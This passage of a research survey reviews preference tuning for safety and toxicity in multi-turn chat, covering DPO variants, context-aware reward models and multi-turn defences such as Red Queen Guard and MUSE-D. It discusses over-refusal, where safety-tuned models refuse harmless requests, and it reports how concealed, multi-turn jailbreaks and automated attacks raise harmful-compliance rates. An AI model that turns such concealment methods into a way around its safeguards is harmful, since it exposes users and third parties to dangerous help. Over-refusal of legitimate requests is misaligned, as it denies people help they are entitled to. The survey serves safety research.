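Whether a neuron fires depends on $x$, which depends on the whole context, including earlier turns. A conversation history unlike any training prompt could therefore reactivate the suppressed neurons. The experiment used only single passages, so it didn't measure how often this happens.

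### Why a comparison of 62 models found less

Jain and colleagues' results are much less encouraging. They ran 62 models on 5,000 prompts in each of 17 languages and scored ten continuations per prompt, each up to 512 tokens long. Base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281 on Perspective API's scale. Preference-tuned models averaged 0.43 standard deviations lower (Cohen's d), and instruction-tuned models, which learn to imitate good answers without comparing pairs, averaged 0.40 lower. The difference between the two tuned groups was only 0.02.

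The choice of algorithm also mattered little. Jain and colleagues compared models trained on the same data with PPO, DPO or the related methods KTO and IPO, and found differences below 0.1 standard deviations at sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters.

To compare the 0.43 gap with the earlier result, we need to convert it back to the toxicity scale. Jain and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.23 for six multilingual models. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap is about 0.09, or roughly 30% of the base models' average. That is about half the relative fall that Li, Yong and Bach measured, and almost all of the gap appears in instruction-tuned models too.

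One possible explanation is the starting model. Developers usually run preference tuning after instruction tuning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, so preference tuning may have had little toxicity left to remove. Li, Yong and Bach started mostly from base models, which had more toxicity to remove.

I don't think this explains much of the disagreement. By the rough calculation above, the average tuned model still scored about 0.19, while Llama-2-13b-chat scored 0.078, the lowest of all 62, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Aya-23 is a useful exception in the first table because Li, Yong and Bach list it with the base models, although its developer, Cohere, released it as an instruction-tuned model. The toxicity pairs still lowered its average score by 59%, about as much as for Llama 2.

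The content of the pairs is a better explanation. Li, Yong and Bach used only toxicity pairs, and they point out that the preference-tuned models in Jain and colleagues' work learned from large, varied datasets. If both replies in a pair are polite and one is more accurate, the model learns nothing about insults from that pair. Jain and colleagues also suspect that the preference data matters more than the algorithm.

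*Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a third set of pairs. The researchers tuned Falcon 11B on pairs of safer and less safe replies, using DPO and a range of alternatives. Average toxicity in adversarial tests fell from over 0.6 to under 0.07. The harm categories include crime, drugs and weapons as well as hate speech, so pairs apparently don't have to be only about toxicity to reduce it. The model got worse at mathematics, and the researchers preferred a loss called Safe-NCA because it best balanced safety and general ability. The choice of algorithm may therefore influence side effects even where it makes little difference to toxicity.

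Differences between the tests probably explain some of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues' prompts averaged about 400 tokens, and their continuations could be 25 times longer than those in the other study, which leaves more room for something toxic. Length clearly affects the scores. The lowest-scoring of their six multilingual models, bloomz-560m, wrote only 96 characters on average, against 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Jain and colleagues suspect that its short, poor text made it look less toxic than it is. Their groups also contain different models, so a difference of 0.02 between group averages doesn't mean that preference tuning had no effect on any particular model. Neither study ran the cleanest test, which would tune one model on toxicity pairs and a copy of it on general pairs, then give both the same prompts.

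When Jain and colleagues replaced the web passages with messages that real users had sent to chatbots, the models produced less toxic text. This is one of their smaller results, but it may matter more for a dialogue model, because multi-turn tuning may have less toxicity to remove in ordinary chat than these benchmarks suggest.

### Newer methods and what they measure

Since 2024, researchers have mostly tried to make single-turn tuning safer by changing the DPO loss. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use safety labels to reverse unsafe preferences, as *BSO* does. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the loss on the resulting pairs is

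$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(u - (s_l - s_w)\Delta\big)$$

where $u$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the ordinary DPO loss, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. The margin $\Delta$ only matters when the preferred reply is safe and the rejected one isn't. At the start of training $u$ is 0, so ordinary DPO updates with a strength of $0.5\beta$. With a margin of 2, the strength is $0.88\beta$, and the update stays strong until the safe reply is well ahead.

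Kim and colleagues report safety close to 100%, though the model also became more conservative. They tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues' method, which generalises SafeDPO, best balanced safety and helpfulness in a 0.5-billion-parameter model when the safety penalty was moderate. Larger penalties made the model less helpful and eventually less safe as well.

*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how training can overfit to one reply in a pair instead of learning the preference between them. This can happen when one reply is much easier to predict from the prompt than the other. The paper measures how much the prompt helps the model predict a reply as $I(x,y)$, the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt minus its uncertainty with the prompt.

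They split a safety dataset into pairs with a small gap in $I$ between the two replies and pairs with a large gap, and trained on each half. The large-gap half produced bigger reward margins in training, but the resulting models were less safe. For Mistral 7B the difference was 1.3 points on one safety benchmark and 4 on another. Their method, B-DPO, keeps all the pairs but multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO loss by weights:

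$$\lambda_w = \frac{2}{1+\rho}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{I(x,y_w)}{I(x,y_l)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If $I$ is twice as large for the preferred reply as for the rejected one, with their setting of $\alpha = 1.5$ the weights are 0.52 and 1.48, so the easier reply counts for less. A further factor keeps the overall size of each update the same as in DPO.

Zhao and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 single-turn pairs. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, first to direct harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark and then under GCG, an automated attack.

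| Training | Qwen2, direct | Mistral, direct | Vicuna, direct | Qwen2, attack | Mistral, attack | Vicuna, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 47.1 | 67.5 | 97.4 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| DPO | 84.0 | 70.3 | 78.9 | 93.5 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| SafeDPO | 86.5 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 90.9 | 46.7 | 79.2 |
| B-DPO | 92.0 | 73.5 | 85.6 | 98.6 | 81.8 | 90.9 |

All three methods made the models safer on direct requests, but DPO and SafeDPO made Qwen2 and Mistral less safe under attack. Testing only direct requests can therefore miss a loss of safety. SafeDPO did slightly better than DPO on direct requests but worse under attack for every model. This comparison mostly tests the margin, because Zhao and colleagues had already made the safe reply the preferred one for every unsafe request, including in the DPO runs.

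B-DPO's lead is probably a little smaller than it looks. Zhao and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by its StrongReject score on Qwen2, where B-DPO beats DPO by 8 points, versus 3 on Mistral and 7 on Vicuna. The attack test also started from only 25 requests. None of their four safety tests includes harmless requests, so they don't measure whether the models started refusing those too.

These studies measured safety or harmfulness rather than toxicity specifically. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a response was safe, Nguyen and colleagues used a learned cost model to score harmfulness, and Kim and colleagues combined a similar model with GPT-based judging. ADPO, a variant covered in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, comes closer to targeting toxicity because its training uses toxic tokens to generate harmful replies and then makes such replies less likely. *Suan*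 (2026) continues this line of research, taking SafeDPO as one of its starting points. But the best evidence on how single-turn tuning affects insults and abuse is still the 2024 work, which used models that are now old and small.

### What remains in conversation

Even good single-turn safety tuning leaves weaknesses that are unrelated to multi-turn conversation. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that models with safety training, including DPO, remain vulnerable to harmful requests disguised by indirect or deceptive wording. They argue that the models often reject harmful prompts without reasoning about why those prompts are harmful.

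A failure in a long conversation could therefore come from the disguise, the number of turns or both. Jiang and colleagues separated these effects in tests on ten models, without adding any safety tuning of their own. The developers had already trained the models to refuse harmful requests and may have used conversations as well as isolated prompts. The results therefore show the failures that remain after ordinary safety training, but don't quite isolate the effect of single-turn tuning.

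The table gives the attack success rate in percent for six of the models, and the average over all ten.

| Model | Direct request | Direct, after extra turns | Concealed, one message | Concealed, three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 0.9 | 64.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 20.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 2.4 | 8.2 | 23.8 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 1.5 | 49.1 | 30.6 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 23.0 | 25.1 | 36.6 | 28.0 |
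| Llama3-8B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 36.8 | 13.4 |
| Average of ten | 4.3 | 4.7 | 32.0 | 39.8 |

On average, extra turns alone added 0.4 points and concealment alone added 28. Spreading the concealed request over three turns added another 8 on average, but it added 32 for Llama3-70B, more than concealment had, and subtracted 23 for Llama3-8B.

Llama3-8B's lower rate may reflect confusion rather than greater safety in conversation. Jiang and colleagues read the replies and found that small models sometimes misunderstood the longer scenario and wrote meaningless plans. A more capable model with the same safety training might understand the scenario and comply more often. In their tests, larger models generally did comply more often than smaller ones from the same family.

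Longer versions had even higher average rates, at 45.7% over four turns and 49.4% over five. At five turns, only Llama3-8B did worse on the single message. But Jiang and colleagues made these versions partly by adding questions and details, so the content changed along with the number of turns. The rise also wasn't steady for every model, as GPT-4o's rate fell from 87.6% to 73.4% and then rose to 85.2%.

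Even the three-turn comparison changes more than the number of turns. The single-message version contains only the user's side of the story, while the three-turn version adds scripted replies in which the model already goes along with the story. The extra compliance could come from those replies rather than from splitting the message into turns. The harmless extra turns can't rule this out, because their scripted replies were only a stock greeting.

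In a smaller test, the same researchers asked GPT-4o either what each of 100 harmful actions was or how to do it. GPT-4o refused every "how to" question and answered 96% of the "what is" questions. This also suggests that its refusals depend on whether a request shows harmful intent, and that the number of messages matters mainly when it helps to hide that intent.

Turn count alone is therefore a weak cause of harmful compliance, and preference pairs that only add a longer history before the same request would probably achieve little. Single-turn pairs with concealed aims might close much of the gap, because most of the average increase in compliance already appears with a single message, but Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model on such pairs. The case for including the conversation in the pairs is stronger for models like Llama3-70B, where the turns increased compliance more than the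 disguise did. These tests don't show whether a dialogue model becomes more insulting as a conversation goes on, because the users were polite and the harmful replies were plans.

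## Reward models that read a reply, its context or the whole conversation

Conversation history can affect training only if the judge of the replies has access to it. In RLHF, the judge is the reward model, and in DPO it is the people or models that label the preference pairs. Developers can give the judge a single exchange, a reply with its history, or a complete conversation.

### One dialogue, three reward models

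In an invented dialogue, a user tells a chatbot that her colleagues make fun of her, and the chatbot asks what they call her. She answers "the whale", and the chatbot says it's sorry to hear that. She then asks where to go on holiday. The chatbot recommends the seaside and says she'd fit right in there, which is insulting only because of the nickname.

Only a reader who knows the nickname would recognize the last reply as an insult. The table shows how each kind of reward model would score it.

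| | Isolated exchange | Reply with its history | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Last user message $x$ and reply $y$ | History $h$ and reply $y$ | Full conversation $C$ |
| Label | Better of two replies to $x$ | Better of two replies after $h$, or safe/unsafe | Better of two conversations |
| Loss on a pair | $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ | $-\log\sigma(r(h,y_w)-r(h,y_l))$ | $-\log\sigma(R(C_w)-R(C_l))$ |
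| What it cannot see | The nickname | What happens after $y$ | Which reply did the damage |

The first model's input is a question about holidays and a friendly suggestion, and it gives the suggestion a high score. More training data wouldn't fix this, because the same exchange appears in thousands of harmless conversations.

The second model reads the nickname and can give the last reply a low score if it has learned from its training data to recognise this sort of cruelty. It would probably have given the earlier question about what the colleagues call her a good score, because it looked like concern at the time.

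The second model's loss also trains it only to tell which reply is better at a given point in a conversation, not whether that conversation is going worse than another. Both replies in a pair follow the same history, so adding a constant to every score after that history doesn't change the loss, just as $Z(x)$ cancels in DPO. For example, scores of 3 and 1 give a loss of 0.13, and so do scores of −7 and −9.

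Training on safe/unsafe labels gives a reward model's scores a fixed meaning. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that reads the conversation history, the last reply and a written set of safety rules. It outputs a label and a reward between 0 and 1. One part of its loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label. Another part compares the same conversation under a stricter and a more lenient version of a rule, so that the reward reflects how serious a violation is.

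They argue that ordinary safety classifiers make poor rewards because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so a policy gets almost no credit for a small improvement. Policies trained with their reward model balanced helpfulness and safety better than the baselines. But the advance they claim is in following new rules and grading severity, so this result isn't evidence that reading the history helped.

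The third model would prefer a conversation in which the chatbot stayed kind. But its label doesn't identify the bad reply, so training penalizes the apology in the middle as much as the insult at the end. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A single label can also favor a conversation that contains an insult, because a rater might well prefer four excellent answers and one jibe to five dull answers, even though the first conversation would fail under the any-turn rule.

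*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise for conversations about images. Its reward combines a helpfulness score and a safety score from every turn, and gives more weight to turns where the model behaves inconsistently, refusing in some attempts and complying in others.

### Anthropic's conversations

Human preference data has been collected during conversations since at least 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At every turn, the worker chose between two replies and continued the conversation from the chosen one. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so roughly three quarters of the comparisons should include earlier replies in their input.

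The resulting reward model is of the second kind. It scored each reply once the reply was complete, and the reinforcement learning didn't account for later turns.

When testing helpfulness, workers chose the better reply. When testing harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. They could try to get toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, so the harmlessness data mixes toxicity with compliance with harmful requests. Harmlessness data makes up about 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons.

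Bai and colleagues measured harm mainly by having workers compare models in live chats and converting their choices into chess-style Elo ratings. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were much less harmful than those trained only on helpfulness data, which were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. The researchers also measured sentiment towards racial and religious groups, but they list no toxicity classifier score among their evaluations.

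They also ran the reward model on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a set of conversations in which every AI reply is labeled harmful or harmless. Replies labeled harmful scored significantly lower. However, the researchers used only the first AI reply from each conversation, so this check provides little evidence about harm that builds up over several turns.

Their accuracy figures cover later turns too. The reward model predicted workers' choices somewhat better on the first exchange than on later ones, where its accuracy stayed roughly constant. This is mildly reassuring, though most of these conversations were short and the labels were noisy. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

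None of the main comparisons includes a model trained only on first-turn pairs, so the results can't show whether the later turns made the models less toxic. In a matched experiment on a different question, Bai and colleagues trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from their earliest system and another on the same number drawn equally from that system and two newer sources. Workers clearly preferred the second model. This fits Gao and colleagues' argument for collecting fresh conversations as the policy changes, but both runs covered only helpfulness.

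Having workers pick the more harmful reply caused a problem specific to multi-turn data. Each chosen reply became part of the history, so the conversation kept getting worse. After the first turn, workers were often choosing between a bad reply and a slightly less bad one, and the models never learned what a skilful answer would look like at that stage. Early versions overreacted and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and they advise others to have workers choose the better reply.

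A dataset can include the histories that single-turn data lacks, even ones where the model has already behaved badly, without showing the model how to recover. After the insult in the invented dialogue, the model would learn very little from a pair of two different insults and would need a pair that contrasts an apology with a second insult.

Anthropic's data also makes baselines in later studies harder to interpret. Other researchers reuse it as ordinary preference data (the general pairs in the Red Queen mixture came from it), so a model tuned on "standard" pairs may already have had a good deal of multi-turn training.

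### Preferences between whole conversations

In standard datasets, the two conversations in a multi-turn pair usually differ only in the last reply. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that this teaches a reward model too little about conversations, so they generated pairs that differ over several turns. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue an existing conversation twice, for up to five turns, playing both user and assistant. In the worse version, every assistant reply answered a slightly different question from the one the user had asked.

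They trained one reward model on about 73,000 ordinary pairs and another on the same pairs plus 31,000 of the new ones, then used each to steer a 9-billion-parameter chatbot. At each of three turns, the chatbot wrote two, four or eight candidate replies and the reward model picked one. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations steered by the second reward model, and the gap generally widened with more candidates.

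This comes closest to a controlled comparison of reward models for conversation, but it has the same problem that the single-turn control exposed in *TurnWise*. The second model had more data, and no comparison model was trained with 31,000 new pairs that differed only in the last reply. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so the baseline went through its data about 2.2 times and the other model about 1.5 times. The researchers recommend fewer than two passes to avoid overfitting, and the baseline exceeded that limit. Gemini also wrote the extra data, played the users and judged the results.

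The only safety result is from the safety portion of RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test of reward models, where accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.7%. The rejected conversations in *MUSIC* were off-target rather than abusive, so a large effect on toxicity would have been surprising.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) trained the policy itself on preferences between complete conversations. They argue that a rater often can't judge a reply without knowing what followed. When a chatbot answers a question by asking for more details, that may be evasive or right, depending on what it does with them.

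Multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) uses a preference model that compares two conversations with the same starting context and outputs the probability that the first is better. Because the model doesn't have to score each conversation separately, it can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which Bradley-Terry scores can't. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after accounting for a penalty on drift from the reference model.

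To get there, the policy plays against itself. At each step, its probability for reply $y$ after history $h$ changes according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid h) \;\propto\; \mu(y \mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y \mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta Q_t(h,y)}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $\mu$ the reference model, $\eta$ the step size and $\alpha$ the price of drift. $Q_t(h,y)$ is the chance that a conversation continuing from $y$ beats a separate conversation that the current policy has from the beginning, minus the drift penalty. Suppose only two replies are possible, the current policy and the reference model both give each a probability of 0.5, and their $Q$ values are 0.6 and 0.4. With a step size of 2, the better reply goes up to 0.60.

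In the second kind of reward model, a constant cancels when two replies follow the same history, so comparing them can only show which reply is better from that point. Comparing with a separate conversation also shows whether the policy should have reached that point at all.

Shani and colleagues tested MTPO on simulated lessons in which one small language model taught another. Google's Gemini Ultra labeled the preferences and judged the final comparison. With 770 million parameters, the better of two MTPO variants beat single-turn RLHF in 72% of comparisons. With 3 billion parameters, it won 93% or 95% (the published table's two entries for this pairing don't add up to 100%). RLHF with a whole-conversation reward model beat the same baseline in 55% of comparisons at the smaller size and 82% at the larger.

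The baseline was reasonable because its labels came from comparing two replies at the same turn, with a prompt to consider their effect on the overall conversation. For a second single-turn baseline, the conversation was continued to its end from each reply before the two were compared. This baseline did no better than the first when a smaller judge compared them. MTPO also beat the second baseline, in 63% of comparisons.

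In a second task, the model sold cars. MTPO reached an average reward of 58.6, based on the sale price, versus 53.2 for whole-conversation RLHF on the same preference data. That task had no single-turn baseline, so the gains over single-turn training were measured only in the lessons.

In one published example, the teacher rudely tells an overwhelmed student that it's the student's own fault, and the labeling prompt favours lessons in which students feel comfortable asking questions. Training on such preferences would plausibly make the teacher more polite, but Shani and colleagues measured which lessons the judge preferred, not toxicity.

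The advantage could also be much smaller for toxicity. The benefit of a teaching decision may take ten turns to appear, whereas most insults are recognisable as soon as the model writes them. Whole-conversation preferences should help most with replies that are harmless in themselves but make a later insult possible, like the question about the nickname.

### Putting the future into a single-turn reward

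Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, showed that a developer can train for later turns with ordinary single-turn software. The trick is to change what the reward model predicts. In place of the quality of a reply, it learns the total reward that the rest of the conversation will bring:

$$Q^{\pi}(h_i,y_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^{j}\, r_{i+j+1} \;\middle|\; h_i, y_i\right]$$

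Here $r_{i+1}$ is the reward that directly follows reply $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method repeats three steps:

1. Collect conversations with the current policy $\pi$ and record how each one went.
2. Train a reward model to predict the discounted total from the history and the reply.
3. Run ordinary single-turn PPO with that reward model, then return to the first step with the new policy.

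The paper proves that if, after every history, the new policy's replies have at least as high a $Q^{\pi}$ on average as the old policy's, the new policy is at least as good over whole conversations. Using the new policy for one reply and the old one from then on can't do worse than using the old one throughout. The same holds for each further reply the new policy takes over, until it writes all of them. The researchers point out that this is a standard result in reinforcement learning. The new part is its use to turn a conversational problem into a series of single-turn ones.

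The paper doesn't apply this method to toxicity, but it could be adapted by giving every toxic reply a reward of −1 and every other reply 0, with $\gamma$ set to 0.9. Suppose that 12% of conversations contain an insult two replies after the question about the nickname, compared with 4% after a simple expression of sympathy. The question is then worth −0.12 × 0.81, or about −0.10, and the sympathy about −0.03. Single-turn PPO would then discourage the question, even though no classifier would label it toxic.

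The example also shows why this might be hard in practice. With 100 recorded conversations for each reply, the difference of 0.065 has a standard error of about 0.03, so there would be barely enough data to detect it. A dialogue model that is rarely toxic would require far more conversations, or a reward model that is good at pooling evidence from similar conversations.

The paper's application is sales, where the model suggests messages to a business's staff and the reward is 1 if the customer does what the business wants, such as buying something or leaving contact details. The paper is a technical note with a method and a proof, and it reports no measured gain over a single-turn baseline. A later version, *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, reports that the approach was effective in simulated sales conversations, but its abstract gives no figure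 for the gain.

### Do reward models notice context?

A reward model that receives the history may still use it poorly. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models that compare two answers and write a verdict, giving them increasingly long contexts. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most did well, and the best was almost always right about questions on a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The 70-billion-parameter models did barely better than one with 8 billion.

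If a user's message and the reply total 350 tokens, a chat reaches 4,000 tokens after 11 or 12 exchanges. But the contexts in this experiment were documents and artificial reasoning problems, in which the judge had to find a relevant passage. An insult that depends on something the user wrote two messages ago should be easier to catch.

Qwen3-8B correctly judged 25% of the safety comparisons in Tang and colleagues' wider benchmark, and 60% after training on long contexts. A score as far below chance as 25% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable verdict, which the researchers found to be a common problem with long inputs. Some of the gain may therefore come from following the answer format. Many reward models can't read chats this long. The one in *MUSIC* reads at most 2,048 tokens, and Anthropic's had limits of 1,024 or 2,048.

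In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on conversations closer to the invented dialogue. They took 118 six-session courses of cognitive behavioural therapy and compared the counsellor's original replies with replies that language models had written to be subtly bad. In the bad replies, the counsellor judges or belittles the client, doesn't listen, or makes the client lose hope. The harm is meant to accumulate without any openly toxic wording. Three therapists checked 200 pairs, and their majority vote matched the intended label in 96% of them.

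Current reward models showed substantial weaknesses on this test, but it isn't clear that context was the reason. They read earlier sessions as summaries and only the most recent turns in full. The preferred and rejected replies also came from different writers, so style could have raised or lowered the models' scores. Running the same pairs without the summaries would show how much the history contributes. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found its multi-turn test harder than its helpfulness test, but the two tests use different prompts.

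The evidence on harmful content comes mostly from guard models, which are safety classifiers such as Llama Guard. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared several using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On conversations written by people, the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, where guessing would give 0.5. This difference didn't show up on synthetic conversations, where scores were near-perfect. Both models accept multi-turn input, so a model can accept the conversation history without using it well.

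Training data can show a guard model which turn made a conversation unsafe. For *CompanionSafe* (2026), a judge marked the unsafe replies in conversations with AI companions. The researchers cut each conversation just after the first unsafe reply to make an unsafe example, and just after the reply before it to make a safe one. In the invented dialogue, the safe example would end with the apology and the unsafe one with the seaside. This addresses the credit assignment problem because the two examples differ by one exchange. But the unsafe example is always the longer of the two, so the classifier could partly learn to label long conversations unsafe. The method also discards everything after the first unsafe reply, including any recovery.

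No published experiment seems to link a multi-turn reward model to lower toxicity with all else equal. Such an experiment would train two reward models on the same labeled conversations, hide the history from one of them, and use each to tune a copy of the same policy. The two policies would probably produce open insults at similar rates, because a classifier can usually recognise "you're a parasite" without the history. The model that sees the history should do better on replies like the one about the seaside, but none of these studies estimates how often chatbots write them.

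## Preference pairs that include the conversation so far

Two safety experiments, Red Queen Guard (2024) and MUSE-D (2025), used DPO on preference pairs that contain the conversation history, and the tuned models gave harmful help far less often in multi-turn tests. It's much less clear how much of the improvement came from including the history.

### Making pairs from failed conversations

Researchers usually start with conversations that went wrong:

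1. They collect conversations in which the model ended up giving a harmful reply, usually with a script or another model playing the user.
2. They keep everything up to the last user message as the history $h$.
3. They use the harmful reply as the rejected reply $y_l$.
4. They get a safe reply $y_w$ to the same history, either from a larger model or by asking the same model to correct itself.
5. They run DPO with the loss $\mathcal{L}(h)$.

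In the dialogue about the nickname, the history would end with the user asking where to go on holiday. The rejected reply would recommend the seaside because she'd fit right in there, and the preferred reply might recommend it for the walks.

A developer could also make a pair from an earlier turn, with the history ending when the user mentions that her colleagues make fun of her. The rejected reply would ask what they call her, and the preferred reply would just offer sympathy. Training on this pair could prevent the later insult, but it would also discourage a reasonable and usually harmless question.

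Putting the history into a pair doesn't force the model to use it. Suppose tuning raises the log-probability of every refusal by $g$ and lowers that of every compliant answer by $g$, whatever came before. The loss on every pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(2\beta g)$$

With $\beta = 0.4$ (the value in MUSE-D) and $g = 3$, the loss is 0.09, down from 0.69 before tuning. So a model that refuses everything can fit these pairs as well as one that has learned to recognise dangerous conversations. Training can distinguish the two only if the data also includes harmless conversations with the helpful answer preferred. Guo and colleagues use 1,000 harmless prompts alongside 600 harmful aims in each round of training. Red Queen Guard's pairs all come from successful attacks, and MUSE-D's from conversations with an automated attacker.

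### Red Queen Guard

Red Queen Guard trains only the last reply in conversations where the user tells a story that conceals a harmful aim and finally asks for a plan. Jiang and colleagues took 11,200 conversations in which Llama 3.1 70B had written the plan, and used those plans as the rejected replies. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the preferred replies, under instructions to refuse, explain why the action was illegal, and refer to the job or relationship the user had mentioned.

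They then tuned three sizes of Llama 3.1 with DPO, training small add-on modules for up to three passes over the data. They tested the models on 5,539 conversations that weren't in the training set. The table also gives scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and AlpacaEval, in which another model judges the quality of answers.

| Model | Training | ASR (%) | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
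|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 19.8 | 48.3 | 27.8 |
| 8B | Red Queen Guard | 1.2 | 48.3 | 26.0 |
| 70B | None | 37.9 | 55.1 | 34.9 |
| 70B | Red Queen Guard | 1.3 | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| 70B | Red Queen Guard and Anthropic's data | 26.0 | 55.0 | 36.2 |
| 405B | None | 50.2 | 64.5 | 32.0 |
| 405B | Red Queen Guard | 0.1 | 64.2 | 32.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack success rate (ASR) is below 1%, but only the largest model achieved this. The other two each failed in about 70 of the 5,539 conversations, or about 1.3%. The difference matters little, since both rates are still very low.

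The scores for the untuned models are a bit more of a problem, because they probably don't come from the 5,539 test conversations. They match the averages that the paper gives elsewhere for the whole multi-turn dataset. This shouldn't matter much for the two larger models if the test set is a fair sample. But the 19.8% for Llama 3.1 8B is the paper's earlier result for Llama 3 8B, a different model, so we don't know exactly how much the smallest model improved.

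The test shared harmful actions with the training data, as well as the 40 scenarios. The dataset contains 1,400 harmful actions, so each one appears in the training pairs eight times on average. A typical test item therefore combined a scenario and an action that had both appeared in training. A model could do very well on the test just by learning to refuse whenever this sort of scenario came up.

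Some of the training pairs may have contained no conversation history. Jiang and colleagues describe stories about five occupations and five relationships, each in versions with one, three, four and five user messages. That makes 40 versions, which matches their number of scenarios. If these are the same 40, a quarter of the "multi-turn" pairs had only one user message.

Red Queen Guard is also weak evidence about toxic output, since the judge detects only harmful plans. The harm categories include hate speech, but Jiang and colleagues note that the stories fit this category poorly, because someone who uses a slur isn't usually carrying out a plan.

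The tuned models did about as well as before on the two general benchmarks. The largest changes were a loss of 1.8 points and a gain of 1.9, both on AlpacaEval. But neither benchmark measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and I expect this to be the main risk. In the training conversations, users claim to be police officers, teachers or worried friends who want to prevent a crime, and the preferred reply is always a refusal. The tuned model might well refuse a real parent who asks how to tell whether a teenager is planning something dangerous.

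### Why adding Anthropic's data undid most of the gain

The 70B model's ASR was 1.3% after training on the Red Queen pairs alone. When Jiang and colleagues added 11,512 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data to the same Red Queen pairs, the ASR was 26.0%, or about 1,440 of the test conversations.

Their explanation, that the ratings were inconsistent and the aims conflicted, fits how Anthropic collected the data. When a worker chooses between a bad reply and a slightly less bad one, the choice can reward partial compliance, which the Red Queen pairs always penalise.

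The training procedure may have contributed too. Jiang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out training data. If the noisier pairs made that loss reach its minimum early, the selected model would have had less training on the Red Queen pairs. They also trained only the 70B model on the mixture and tuned no model on Anthropic's pairs alone, so we can't isolate the effect of those pairs.

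Both halves of the mixture contained conversation histories, so the result didn't come from single-turn data diluting multi-turn data. It suggests that what the pairs reward matters a great deal, even when they include the conversation so far.

### How MUSE-D picks earlier turns

MUSE-D trains on the end of a failed conversation and also on earlier turns that seem to have led there. To find those turns, *MUSE* uses Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that tries many continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. Here an attacking model has many conversations about the same harmful request, which branch off from one another at different turns. For each turn, the search records $N$, the number of simulated conversations that passed through it, and $Q$, the number of those that ended in a harmful reply. The risk ratio is

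$$\text{risk} = \frac{Q}{N}$$

If 12 conversations pass through a turn and 9 of them end badly, the turn's ratio is 0.75. Turns with a ratio above a threshold go into the training set.

A high ratio doesn't mean the reply at that turn caused the harm. If every conversation begins with the same innocent question and half of them succeed, that question gets a ratio of 0.5. The search also returns more often to branches that have worked, so the ratios tend to overstate the risk in ordinary conversations.

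The paper gives the threshold as 5, which can't be right because each conversation adds either 0 or 1 to $Q$, so the ratio never exceeds 1. With a threshold of 5, no earlier turn would qualify, and MUSE-D would train only on the ends of conversations. The intended value may have been 0.5, or the number may come from the ten-point scale on which GPT-4o rated the replies, where the cut-off was also 5. The introduction also describes weighting the examples by risk, but the published loss gives every pair the same weight. It's therefore hard to know exactly which turns the models trained on, or how much weight each turn had.

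For a pair from the end of a conversation, the input is the history followed by the original harmful request in plain words. For a pair from an earlier turn, the input is the history followed by the attacker's message from that turn, which may look harmless. In both cases, the model produces the preferred reply by rewriting its own. The loss is $\mathcal{L}(h)$, averaged over all the pairs.

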